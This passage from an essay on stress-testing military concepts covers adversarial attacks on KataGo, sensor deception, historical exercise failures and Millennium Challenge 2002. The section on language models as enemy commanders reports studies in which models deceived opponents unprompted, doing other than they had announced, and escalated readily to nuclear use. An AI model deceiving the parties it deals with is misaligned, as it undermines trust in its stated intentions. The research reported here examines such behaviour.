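In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones, and the rules then barred it from recapturing. Most of the other attacks were variations on the original ring. Humans could see the resemblance and easily defend against them, but the program had not learned the general pattern.

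The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker became almost harmless when the defender searched further ahead, and during the nine rounds the attackers needed 18 times as much computing as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but attackers that could keep learning remained a problem. Likewise, a staff that adds an enemy's latest trick to its simulated scenarios may protect its concept against little more than that trick.

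MADRID, a newer method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), tests a program without training an attacker. It searches for varied situations in which trained programs make poor decisions. The method is fast and works with different kinds of programs, so it could provide an early check on many concepts. But finding a situation in which a concept fails does not show that an enemy could create that situation.

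### Deception

Deception is a separate problem because the enemy chooses part of what the sensors detect and part of what the model-builders know. Developers can train a poker program to handle bluffs because they know every card in the deck, but military planners don't know all of the enemy's capabilities. If the enemy has hidden a new missile, or staged unusually slow exercises for foreign satellites to photograph, the simulator will contain the wrong forces. Self-play will then find strategies that work against the simulated forces rather than the real ones. Domain randomization won't correct this if it varies the missile's range around a false figure.

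An opponent can also make sensor reports misleading without making the sensors less accurate. Suppose the island's sensors recognise 90% of supply ships but mistake 10% of decoys for supply ships. If the invader sends 50 supply ships and 50 decoys, the sensors identify 50 vessels as supply ships, of which five are decoys. If the invader sends 450 decoys with the same 50 supply ships, the sensors identify 90 vessels as supply ships, of which 45 are decoys, and half the missiles aimed at these targets are wasted. Testing the sensors would not reveal how many decoys the invader intended to send.

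In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre describes how Marines deceived a robot's detection system, which DARPA had developed under its Squad X programme. Business Insider reports that DARPA's team spent six days working with the Marines to improve the system. The Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and one walked up behind branches from a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*.

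According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the Marines needed only a day to work out how to fool the camera. The reports of this episode all rely on Scharre's book, and an informal game can't give a reliable detection rate. But the story shows that a detector's success with people who behave normally may reveal little about how well it detects people who are trying to fool it. A newer system might well detect someone hidden in a box, but the Marines could then try something else.

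It is unclear whether AI will give more help to the side that hides or the side that searches. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) suggested that deception might be AI's most important military use. Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book on nuclear deterrence, which describes "fog-of-war machines". In a review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) writes that these machines would combine AI-generated fake media with false radio and radar signals. Geist thinks the limits of reasoning under uncertainty make complete awareness of the battlefield impossible. In another review, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, Lin (2025) uses "More Data Is Not the Answer" as a heading.

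Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's position with fears that advanced AI will make a disarming first strike more tempting. Testing today's sensors against today's decoys cannot settle the matter, because both will change. A searcher can combine radar, heat and radio sensors so that a decoy has to fool all three, and the hider can respond with better decoys or jamming, as both armies in Ukraine have done. A concept that depends on finding the enemy therefore needs scores for several levels of enemy deception, including levels the staff has never observed.

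### Language models as enemy commanders

Language models can read a scenario, invent a bluff and respond to events that no scriptwriter foresaw. This makes them more flexible opponents than fixed scripts, but this flexibility doesn't show that they behave like human commanders.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts. In its wargame, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams could choose from 21 actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game, with one model writing the discussion and decisions of a whole team. Each set-up ran for 80 games.

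For 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from the experts in how often it chose the action. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts on this measure. With only 48 human teams, the study could have missed some real differences. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another, which the paper calls "farcical harmony". Asking the models to write longer discussions generally made their decisions more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human level.

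The most serious problem for simulated enemies was that the models could not play different kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues described all the players on some teams as strict pacifists and all those on others as aggressive sociopaths, but this made no significant difference to what the teams did. A staff that asked these models to play a cautious general and then a reckless one might therefore have tested its concept against effectively the same opponent both times.

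The three models are old, and newer ones may be better at this. The study also provides little evidence of how well models imitate a foreign enemy, because both the experts and the models played American advisers. Even a perfect match with the experts would not have shown that a model could predict decisions in Beijing.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models in charge of opposing nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the opponent's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

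The models deceived their opponents without being told to. Claude did what it announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but in the middle range, around the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than announced 70% of the time. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had noted that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, and predicted a conventional mobilisation. In another game, Gemini noted that such empty threats could hide a real nuclear attack, but still predicted only a nuclear threat. Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped deception.

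Both sides used nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time.

None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when they were losing. Real leaders sometimes concede, as when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. The island concept assumes that invaders who run short of fuel can be defeated or will give up. Testing it against an opponent that never concedes could make it look worse than it is, and make a concept designed to destroy the enemy completely look better by comparison.

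Some of Payne's findings about individual models rest on few games. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of time pressure and scenario. No humans played for comparison. Payne argues that AI simulations are useful for strategic analysis only after researchers have calibrated them against human reasoning.

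Other experiments differ on how readily language models escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models escalated early in the game, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that 12 newer models carried similar risks and that better reasoning did not remove them. But League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers and were surprised when their AI players at first avoided war. They then raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons. The cause of AI escalation is still unknown and could be the model, the scenario or the wording of the instructions, so a staff would need to vary all three before treating a simulated enemy's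 aggression as a prediction.

Historical records offer a partial check. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models into six roles in a dispute over Greenland and compared their actions with human behaviour in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This is a better test than asking whether a model's reasoning sounds plausible, although past leaders faced different weapons and opponents. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by not claiming that its models mirror human decision-makers or states. It mainly studies how the models respond to the structure of a game and what their private reasoning shows about why.

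### Using many AI opponents

An AI opponent that defeats a concept with moves a real enemy could make has found a real weakness, even if it doesn't resemble an enemy commander. A broad set of AI opponents might explore more possibilities than a human red team, the group that plays the enemy in an exercise. Despite their warnings, Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that language models could test far more scenarios than human wargames, which are slow and expensive.

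The Go program KataGo is good evidence for this. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before their attackers found them. Once the ring attack was public, other people repeated it against several Go programs. Humans could understand and use the weakness once it was found, but the attacking AI was better at finding it.

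The benefit depends on how different the opponents are. If 100 opponents each have an independent 5% chance of finding a particular weakness, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will find it. If all 100 are the same language model with different names and instructions, the chance may be little better than 5%. Combining different models with opponents trained by reinforcement learning should help, but they will still share the simulator's errors and omissions. For example, if a simulator has no cardboard boxes, an AI opponent can't use one to approach the DARPA robot, as the Marines did.

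An opponent, like the concept being tested, can win by exploiting a simulator error. Before rejecting a concept that loses, a staff should therefore check whether the winning attack would work outside the simulator. It should be even more cautious about a concept that survives every attack, because the attacks give only a lower bound on how exploitable the concept is.

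## Three exercise lessons that failed in war

Tank destroyers, asdic and the Sparrow missile all did well in peacetime trials and then disappointed in battle. These cases are useful because each has both a trial result and a combat result, which no AI-designed concept yet has. The trials used real people and equipment, but somebody still had to choose the scoring rules, the opponent's behaviour and the test conditions, and each of these choices caused trouble in one of the cases.

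### Tank destroyers

After German armoured divisions defeated France in 1940, the US Army urgently wanted a way to stop tanks. Lesley McNair, the general in charge of organising and training its ground forces, favoured guns because he thought it wasteful to use a $35,000 tank against another tank when a gun costing a fraction of that could do the job. The army would keep many of its antitank guns in a mobile reserve, rush them to wherever enemy tanks broke through, and destroy the tanks with massed fire.

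In *Seek, Strike, and Destroy*, Gabel (1985) thinks an exaggerated fear of the tank shaped U.S. tank destroyer doctrine. Americans read that 6,000 German tanks had overwhelmed the French and British, but the Germans had about 2,200. Americans also overlooked how closely the German tanks worked with infantry, artillery and aircraft.

In the autumn of 1941, the army tried out the mobile reserve in two sets of manoeuvres involving entire field armies. HistoryNet reports that three regiment-sized antitank groups took part in Louisiana and six in the Carolinas. Nobody fired live shells, so umpires used a rulebook that McNair had signed to decide which tanks and guns were lost.

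The U.S. Army's *Umpire Manual* (1941) favoured antitank guns over tanks. If a gun opened fire from 300 yards on vehicles driving towards it, the umpires ruled two of them out of action, without allowing for misses or armour thickness. Ten guns could therefore stop a charge by 20 tanks every time. The manual counted all cannon, as well as the heavy .50-calibre machine gun, as effective antitank weapons.

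Umpires counted an antitank gun as lost only if an armoured vehicle reached it, so no shell or bullet could destroy it. The manual acknowledged that supporting fire would destroy some guns in a real attack, but it assumed these losses would be few and impracticable to calculate. A later change to the manual allowed artillery, mortars and foot soldiers to silence the guns, and stopped vehicle-mounted machine guns from knocking out tanks. But Gabel describes the Louisiana rules in their original form, in which a tank could destroy a gun only by overrunning it. A computer search under those rules would have recommended buying antitank guns, much as EURISKO recommended armoured ships.

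McNair was pleased with the Louisiana results and said that mobile antitank defence promised "marked success", but even the umpires' own figures supported keeping guns with the infantry divisions rather than in a mobile reserve. Only one battalion from the three mobile groups fought a major action against tanks in two weeks. The infantry divisions' own guns, mostly in fairly static positions, accounted for the vast majority of the tanks "destroyed".

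The mobile groups did better in the Carolinas. On 20 November, one of them caught a tank regiment stranded without infantry behind its opponents' lines. The guns covered every escape route, and the regiment could do little but charge them. During one six-day exercise, two armoured divisions lost 844 tanks, 82 more than they were supposed to have. Time's *Battle of the Carolinas* reported that this was possible because destroyed tanks "came to life next morning".

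Jacob Devers, the head of the Armored Force, said, "We were licked by a set of umpire rules." He had an obvious interest in blaming the rules, and Gabel gives other reasons for the defeat. Observers repeatedly noted that the tanks attacked piecemeal and that the armoured divisions had too little infantry. With better rules, the guns would have won less often, but the tanks would probably still have done badly.

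The army had also begun planning a huge antitank force before the manoeuvres, which seem to have confirmed that decision more than they tested it. On 18 August, a War Department planner proposed 220 battalions, which would have taken up about a quarter of the army's ground combat units. On 27 November, the department ordered the first 53 of what it now called tank destroyer battalions. A week later it removed the existing antitank battalions from the divisions, although those battalions had done most of the antitank fighting in Louisiana.

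The two sides also drew different lessons. The embarrassed Armored Force reorganised its divisions to include more infantry and to fight in mixed teams. The antitank side, which had apparently won, did not re-examine its ideas. Its manual, published in June 1942, described enemy tanks that drove into battle in large masses at top speed and tried to overrun guns. That was a fair description of American tanks in 1941. Gabel thinks the manual's writers probably took the Carolinas ambush as their model operation.

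German tanks in Tunisia instead advanced slowly, stopping often to observe, with concealed antitank guns covering them and infantry and artillery close by. A tank destroyer that moved to attack them exposed itself to those guns. Most early tank destroyers were half-tracks carrying a 75-mm gun originally designed in 1897, and others were light trucks with a 37-mm gun. One 37-mm gun hit a German Mark IV tank five times at 1,000 yards with no visible effect.

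The first results were misleadingly good. In November 1942, a single company captured the town of Gafsa, took 400 prisoners in three actions and claimed 15 tanks, mainly because the enemy had neglected basic security. In February 1943, at Kasserine Pass, German forces beat scattered tank destroyer units one at a time. A month later, at El Guettar, an intact battalion met the kind of massed tank attack its manual described. With help from part of another battalion, it turned back about 50 tanks and claimed 30 of them, but lost about 20 of the 28 half-tracks in the fight. The 1941 rules would have allowed such losses only if tanks had driven right up to the guns. According to Gabel, this was the only time in the North African and Italian campaigns that a united tank destroyer battalion stopped a concerted tank attack.

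Field commanders corrected the idea much faster than the institution did. They split up the battalions almost at once and sent the guns to the front line to protect infantry. In March 1943, four months after the first fight, Allied headquarters in North Africa told its forces not to use tank destroyers offensively. A revised manual, still based on the assumption that tanks would attack in masses, did not appear until July 1944. The army closed the tank destroyer centre in November 1945.

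One of the corrections was itself a mistake, because it relied on a lesson from real combat in North Africa that didn't hold in the Ardennes. Self-propelled guns were hard to hide in North Africa's open country, so the army ordered half of its battalions to use towed guns instead. In the Ardennes in December 1944, towed guns made up 65 of the 77 tank destroyers that First Army lost in the first critical week. Crews couldn't move them quickly enough, and some lost theirs in the mud.

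Weapon tests misled the army too. Before the Normandy landings, ordnance tests indicated that tank destroyer guns could pierce a Tiger tank's frontal armor at 2,000 yards. In Normandy, no tank destroyer could reliably stop a Tiger at more than 50 yards. The army then fired at the hulks of Panther tanks and found that only two of its weapons, a 90-mm antiaircraft gun and a 105-mm howitzer with special shells, regularly penetrated the frontal armor. A tank destroyer with the 90-mm gun reached the front in September.

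The tank destroyers themselves were useful. Crews found that the vehicles made good artillery and were excellent at destroying fortified positions, and a sample of 49 battalions in Europe destroyed an average of 34 tanks and self-propelled guns each. These successes came from uses that the crews had largely worked out for themselves. The failure was in the operational concept of a massed reserve that would hunt down tanks on its own. Gabel blames this on a false picture of how the Germans fought, with the umpire rules as one contributing cause. His account supports the claim that biased rules helped to protect a bad idea from criticism, which is narrower than the claim Devers made.

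### Asdic

Asdic, now called sonar, sends a pulse of sound through the water and detects the echo from a submarine's hull. The Royal Navy developed it after German U-boats came close to cutting off Britain's supplies in 1917. Before the Second World War, the Admiralty believed that asdic "to a large extent robs [submarines] of their chief advantage, i.e., their invisibility", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981).

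This confidence may have affected diplomacy as well as tactics. In 1935 Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany to rebuild its submarine force. The Naval Submarine League suggests that Britain did so partly because of assurances from asdic's developers, and also because the government wanted to avoid a confrontation and senior officers placed little value on submarines.

The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the navy had tested its antisubmarine tactics only by day, in good weather, in limited areas and for short periods. Operators therefore had little practice at searching for days at a time in rough seas, where waves and the ship's own movement make echoes harder to hear. The exercises also dealt almost entirely with protecting the battle fleet, and the navy did little to prepare to defend slow merchant convoys.

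Asdic also had physical limits that a good exercise result could hide. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, gives its range in 1940 as about 2,000 metres. At less than about 200 metres the pulse and the echo merged, so a destroyer lost contact just before it dropped its depth charges, and the submarine could turn away in that time.

The greater problem was that a detection rate from these exercises applied only to submerged submarines. Suppose that escorts detect 80% of submarines that attack underwater but only 5% of those that attack on the surface at night. If every attack in an exercise is underwater, the detection rate is 80%. If 70% of wartime attacks are on the surface, the rate falls to 27.5%, even though the equipment works as well as before. The enemy chooses what share of its attacks to make on the surface, as with the island invader's decoys.

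In 1940 U-boats evaded detection on a large scale by attacking on the surface at night, although the Admiralty had expected asdic to reveal them. A surfaced U-boat was hard to see in the dark because so little of it stood above the water. It was also much faster than a submerged one, and faster than the small corvettes that escorted many convoys. Within a few days in October 1940, U-boats sank 20 of the 35 ships in convoy SC 7 and 12 of the 49 in convoy HX 79.

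Historians disagree about how far overconfidence was to blame. A University of Glasgow thesis, *British anti submarine tactics 1926-1940*, traces the usual account to Stephen Roskill, the official historian of the war at sea. In this account, faith in asdic led the navy to neglect antisubmarine tactics, especially for convoys, so it had to improvise when war came. George Franklin's 2003 book *Britain's Anti-Submarine Capability* argues that the navy took the submarine threat much more seriously between the wars than Roskill's account suggests.

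Night surface attack was also a known tactic. German submarines had used it in the First World War, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats in 1940, had attacked a convoy that way in 1918. British submariners also knew that darkness mattered. The Friends of the Royal Navy Submarine Museum's *British and Allied Submarine* says that one flotilla in the Mediterranean practised at night without lights in 1938 and 1939. Its commander "at last" persuaded the navy to accept this for the combined fleet manoeuvres of 1939.

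That detail makes the case more like that of the tank destroyers than it first appears. Ships exercise with lights on to avoid collisions, and a submarine showing lights can't make a realistic surprise attack at night. A sensible safety rule had therefore helped to keep the most dangerous form of attack out of the trials. The Germans did go beyond the conditions the British had tested, but those conditions covered less than British submariners already knew to be possible.

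Other causes contributed to the losses of 1940. Britain had too few escorts, and that summer it kept many of them near its coasts in case of invasion. Even with a realistic view of asdic, the navy would still have struggled to protect its convoys with the ships it had.

The correction depended mainly on new equipment. Early ship-mounted radar could sometimes find a surfaced U-boat by the spring of 1941, and a much better set began to reach escorts that year. Radar, more aircraft, better training and radio direction finding made surface attacks increasingly dangerous over the next two years. This forced U-boats to spend more time underwater, and asdic became more useful again because it could find submerged submarines, as the interwar navy had correctly believed.

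### The Sparrow missile

The US Navy and Air Force expected the Sparrow missile to change air combat by letting a fighter destroy an enemy before the two pilots could see each other. The missile steered towards the fighter's radar signal reflected off the target, so the fighter had to keep its radar on the target until the missile arrived. The services were confident enough in missiles that the first versions of the F-4 Phantom, the main US fighter over Vietnam, had no built-in gun.

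The Sparrow's designers intended it for use against bombers. Tests mostly used drones that flew high and fairly straight, and the crews knew what the target was and where to expect it. Technicians could also prepare each missile carefully. The results led both services to expect most Sparrows to hit.

The first Sparrow victories over North Vietnam, on 17 June 1965, came in a head-on interception much like the ones the missile was designed for. Later fights were less like them. In early 1969, Captain Frank Ault completed a review for the US Navy of why its missiles were performing so badly. His report covered nearly 600 air-to-air missiles of all types that Navy and Air Force pilots had fired in about 360 engagements between June 1965 and September 1968. They achieved about one kill for every ten attempts to fire. The Sparrow alone did about as badly, with roughly 600 launches and fewer than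 60 kills over the whole war.

The rules of engagement removed much of the missile's advantage. Many US aircraft were in the air, so pilots usually had to identify a target by sight before firing to avoid shooting down their own side. By then they were often too close for the missile, which needed time after launch to arm itself and start steering. The small North Vietnamese fighters could also turn hard, and at low altitude the radar had trouble separating them from reflections off the ground.

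Maintenance was another problem, because heat, humidity, rough handling and repeated carrier landings damaged the early Sparrow's electronics. A missile in service might fly on many missions before anyone fired it, while one prepared for a test was not exposed to months of this treatment. Many aircrews also had little practice judging whether a fast-turning target was within the missile's limits.

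These problems multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pilot fires within the missile's limits half the time, the missile works half the time, it can follow a turning target half the time, and its fuse then destroys the target three times in four. The chance of a kill is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.09

A test that supplies a carefully prepared missile, a correct launch position and a target that flies straight measures little more than whether the missile hits under those conditions. Such a test could produce a kill rate of 75% without any of the shots being faked.

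The combat figure also depends on how pilots used the missile. They often fired two Sparrows at one target to improve their chances, and if the first destroyed it, the second counted as a miss. They also fired some missiles they knew were unlikely to hit, to make an enemy break off an attack. Counting kills per engagement would raise the figure, but the gap is too wide for a change of definition to close.

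Ault's report came more than three years after the first Sparrow kill. He examined the whole system, from design and manufacture to storage, maintenance and aircrew training, and made over 200 recommendations. The Navy opened its fighter weapons school, known as Topgun, in March 1969. Before the bombing of North Vietnam stopped in 1968, the Navy had shot down two to three enemy aircraft for each one it lost in air combat. In the last phase of the war, the Navy's ratio was about twelve to one, while the Air Force's changed much less.

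Training probably deserves much of the credit, but the numbers are small, and the Navy also came to rely more on the heat-seeking Sidewinder, which scored most of its later victories. Fixing the Sparrow took longer. A version for closer fights arrived around the end of the 1960s, and one with more reliable solid-state electronics followed in the mid-1970s. In the 1991 Gulf War, a much-improved Sparrow scored most of the coalition's air-to-air kills, and the coalition also had better means of identifying targets at a distance.

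### How typical are these cases?

We chose these three cases because they failed, so they can't show how often exercise lessons fail, for much the same reason that the top score in a search is a poor estimate of a concept's value. Historians also have more to explain when a confident prediction goes wrong, while a plan that worked as expected may get one sentence in a campaign history.

Suppose armed forces take 100 lessons from exercises into war, and 80 of them hold up. Historians write about half of the 20 failures, but only one in 20 of the successes. Readers will find ten failures and four successes, and may conclude that exercises mislead 71% of the time when the true figure is 20%. The same problem affects Millennium Challenge 2002, which is famous because it went wrong.

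The US Navy's games between the world wars are the best-known success. Students and staff at the Naval War College played more than 300 of them, many against an imaginary Japanese fleet. Joseph Reeves, who taught tactics there in the 1920s, learned from the games that an aircraft carrier's strength depended heavily on how many aircraft it could launch at once. He then took command of the fleet's aircraft and had the crew of the carrier *Langley* practise until the ship could operate several times as many as before, which showed that the idea was physically possible. Admiral Chester Nimitz exaggerated when he said in 1960 that, after all those games, only the kamikaze attacks near the end of the war had come as a surprise. Japanese skill with torpedoes at night badly surprised American commanders off Guadalcanal in 1942. But the Pacific war broadly followed the long, step-by-step advance that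 many of the games had explored.

The 1941 manoeuvres also produced good lessons. The Armored Force learned that tanks need infantry with them, and the fighting in Tunisia confirmed it. Gabel, in *The U.S. Army GHQ Maneuvers of 1941*, credits the exercises with giving the army experience in teamwork between its branches. The infantry lesson was more reliable than the one about mobile guns because it didn't rest on the umpires' decisions alone. German divisions had already used tanks and infantry together in Poland and France.

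Almost every account also leaves out the ideas that did badly in exercises. These ideas usually go no further, so nobody finds out whether they would have worked in war. A historian would need to know that to measure how well exercises predict combat, because an exercise that wrongly rejects half of all good ideas could still have an excellent record on the few it approves.

The three failures show that a large trial with real soldiers, ships or missiles can give a badly wrong answer to its main question, and that good results can then delay the correction. They also show where to look for such errors, because in each case people knew before the war about the feature of the trial that later mattered: the rule protecting the guns, the lights on submarines at night, and the straight-flying drones.

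Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were, because every trial leaves out a great deal and most omissions do no harm. The 1941 umpires also ignored the effects of smoke and treated gas shells like ordinary explosive ones. The gas simplification did no harm, since neither side used gas against the other's troops in the campaigns that followed. A critic in 1941 could have listed many unrealistic features of the manoeuvres, but could not have told from the exercise itself which ones would matter.

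A fair estimate of how often exercises mislead would have to start before a war. An armed force could record what it concluded from each exercise, including the ideas it rejected and how confident it was, and then check the whole list against later fighting. Some conclusions would still be untested, either because the war never created the right situation or because the enemy had learned of them and avoided that situation.

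## Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 came closer than the three older cases to testing a whole operational concept. Real US headquarters (Blue) fought a human opponent (Red), and computer models calculated most of the combat. Red crippled the American fleet at the start. The controllers then restored most of the ships, and Blue won. Red's commander said the result was scripted. The command that ran the exercise at first denied this, but admitted it in its final report.

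### The concept and its test

Rapid decisive operations was a concept for ending regional wars in weeks instead of months. General William Kernan led Joint Forces Command, which developed it, and Major General Dean Cash directed the command's experiments. *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (Kernan and Cash, 2002) explains the ideas behind the concept.

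A fairly small force would strike quickly at whatever the enemy most depended on, rather than try to destroy its army piece by piece. Under "effects-based operations", commanders would choose each action for its expected effect on the enemy, and would use diplomacy, money and information as well as weapons. In the exercise, for example, Blue cut Red's oil income by attacking the power supply for oil production. "Operational net assessment" would combine intelligence from many agencies and set out the effects of each action. A standing team of 55 specialists would save the weeks usually spent assembling a headquarters.

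The concept had already done badly in smaller tests. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) say that independent analysts advised scrapping its main parts, and that the command got rid of the analysts. Both men served on teams that challenged the concept, so they are not neutral. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) describes a 2001 game in which the controllers announced that Blue had destroyed all 21 of Red's buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The command then told Congress that the game supported effects-based operations.

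The 2002 exercise ran from 24 July to 15 August, cost $250 million and involved about 13,500 people. It used nine sites for live forces and 17 for simulation, and linked 42 models. The scenario was a war in 2007 against a country resembling Iran or Iraq, with 350 people on Blue and 90 on Red. Retired Marine Lieutenant General Paul Van Riper commanded Red. His critique, available from the National Security Archive as *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), is dated 12 August. The Pentagon did not release it until 2024, with parts blacked out.

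Van Riper quotes the command's analysis plan, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept and did not include rejection. An experiment can succeed by showing that an idea needs work, and Kernan expected some things to fail, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*. But success defined this way is not evidence for the concept, because a bad concept would also meet the definition.

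The same applies to a guaranteed victory. Suppose a concept is equally likely to be good or bad, and that good concepts win 80% of fair exercises and bad ones 40%. After a win, the probability that the concept is good is

P(good | win) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67

If the controllers ensure that every concept wins, both rates become 100% and the probability stays at 0.5.

### The opening strike

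Blue gave Red an ultimatum that expired at 10 a.m. US Eastern time on 27 July. Van Riper had tried twice to open talks. Early that morning he saw a second group of amphibious ships pass through the Strait of Hormuz and decided to strike first.

Red avoided using radio as far as possible while it prepared to attack. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers signalled to aircraft with lights. According to Zenko, Red then fired missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats packed with explosives attacked the fleet. Van Riper said the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

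The speedboats became the best-known part of the attack. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes a version in which the boats made their movements seem routine, then attacked on a code word in a radio call to prayer. The column casts doubt on whether they could have hit all the main ships at once. But Van Riper wrote that Red's small boats had minimal effect in the exercise, and a reporter at the September briefing said Van Riper blamed cruise missiles for most of the naval losses. Whether speedboats can defeat a navy is therefore largely separate from what happened in the exercise.

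Zenko reports that 19 ships were sunk, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Jones also gives 19 in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. Van Riper relied on a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare, who counted four amphibious ships among the losses, not five. His table also separates destroyed ships from those that were only out of action, so "sunk" is probably too strong for some of the 19.

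The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Several ships that the officer considered out of action became fully operational again. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue. If so, the figure of four was based on the exercise schedule rather than on an estimate of the damage.

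A later check found that a flaw in the linked models had kept Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer recalculated the losses without any hits from air-launched missiles, and one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*. This correction favoured Blue, because real defences would have missed some of those missiles and used up ammunition on the rest. The flaw alone therefore explains very little of the result.

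The strike also exposed a failure of warning that had nothing to do with how the models calculated damage. On 26 July, Red rehearsed with about two thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Blue did not react. An assessment dated 15 July had noted training consistent with a simultaneous missile attack on a valuable ship. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, said that operational net assessment "obviously" failed, because Blue's staff had no idea that the attack was coming. Blue's commander suspected it, though apparently from talking to other commanders. Both sides of the dispute agree that the staff was not warned, which makes this the exercise's most reliable finding about the concept.

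### What the controllers prevented

Red could not begin major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., because there were too few people to run the models around the clock. Zenko says neither side could attack at night, but a control message of 29 July, which Van Riper quotes, allowed Blue to start ground combat while Red could only defend itself. A concept that relies on acting faster than the enemy needs staffs that can keep up the pace when tired. Blue's staff faced almost no new attacks for half of each day, so the exercise could not properly test whether it could keep up that pace.

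The controllers also protected Blue's deployment. Before play began, they skipped 17 days in which the first US ships and some air and ground units reached the region. They did not allow Red to carry out its plans to lay mines and fire on US ships from unidentified merchant vessels during that time. Later they refused a request to have terrorists shoot down an airliner carrying US forces, because the computer handling the deployment was short of memory and they could not interrupt its run.

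This undermines the claim that US forces could deploy quickly to a war while an enemy tried to stop them. Even with the protection, Blue took another 23 days to bring in enough forces and begin its offensive, by Van Riper's count. But skipping the 17 days also hurt Blue, because its ships started the exercise inside the Gulf, where Red could hit them.

Blue had weapons that did not exist yet, including an airborne laser and two destroyers of a new class, while Red had to justify each of its own weapons in detail. Blue also fired 117 ship-launched interceptors at ballistic missiles. Van Riper calculated that this was 67 more than Blue could have had, even if the first 50 had arrived a year ahead of schedule. Including future weapons is reasonable in a game set five years ahead, but the results depend on the assumption that those weapons would work and arrive in time, so the game did not show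 that Blue could have protected its ships and bases from missiles in 2007.

From 29 July the exercise director sent orders to Red's chief of staff instead of to Van Riper. Under that day's instructions, Red's air defences had to switch on their radars and "absorb expected BLUE strikes". If this did not clear a route for the landings, the controllers would turn the defences off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* quotes an Air Force general who said stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. Success against defences that had been ordered to expose themselves is weak evidence for that claim, although it may be true of some earlier strikes.

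The scripting also affected operational net assessment. Blue could not find Red's commander in the simulation, so from 5 August the controllers supplied his location each day until a planned raid killed him on 9 August. Blue's commander had praised a different special operations plan as proof that the assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the information for that plan came from the control group, which later linked it to the assessment's database. Planted intelligence can test how quickly a staff plans a raid, but not whether the staff could have found the target.

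The controllers also helped Blue finish the war. When Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, they had Red's troops surrender on two of them. They never allowed Red to use chemical weapons. They first told Van Riper that using them would be out of character for the commander he was playing, and later that Blue's response would be too secret for the exercise. Kernan explained that contaminated landing areas would have caused delays, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. The limited aircraft time was a good reason to protect the schedule, but a successful landing under these conditions can't show that the concept would be decisive against an enemy free to use its strongest weapons.

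Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser. He is a party to this dispute and had opposed the ideas behind the concept before the exercise began, but the command's own 752-page final report supports his main charge. Zenko quotes it as saying that the controllers constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that this ensured Blue's victory. The report also attributes Blue's success mainly to larger and better forces, although the concept promised to replace mass with speed and knowledge.

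### Whether the strike was a simulation error

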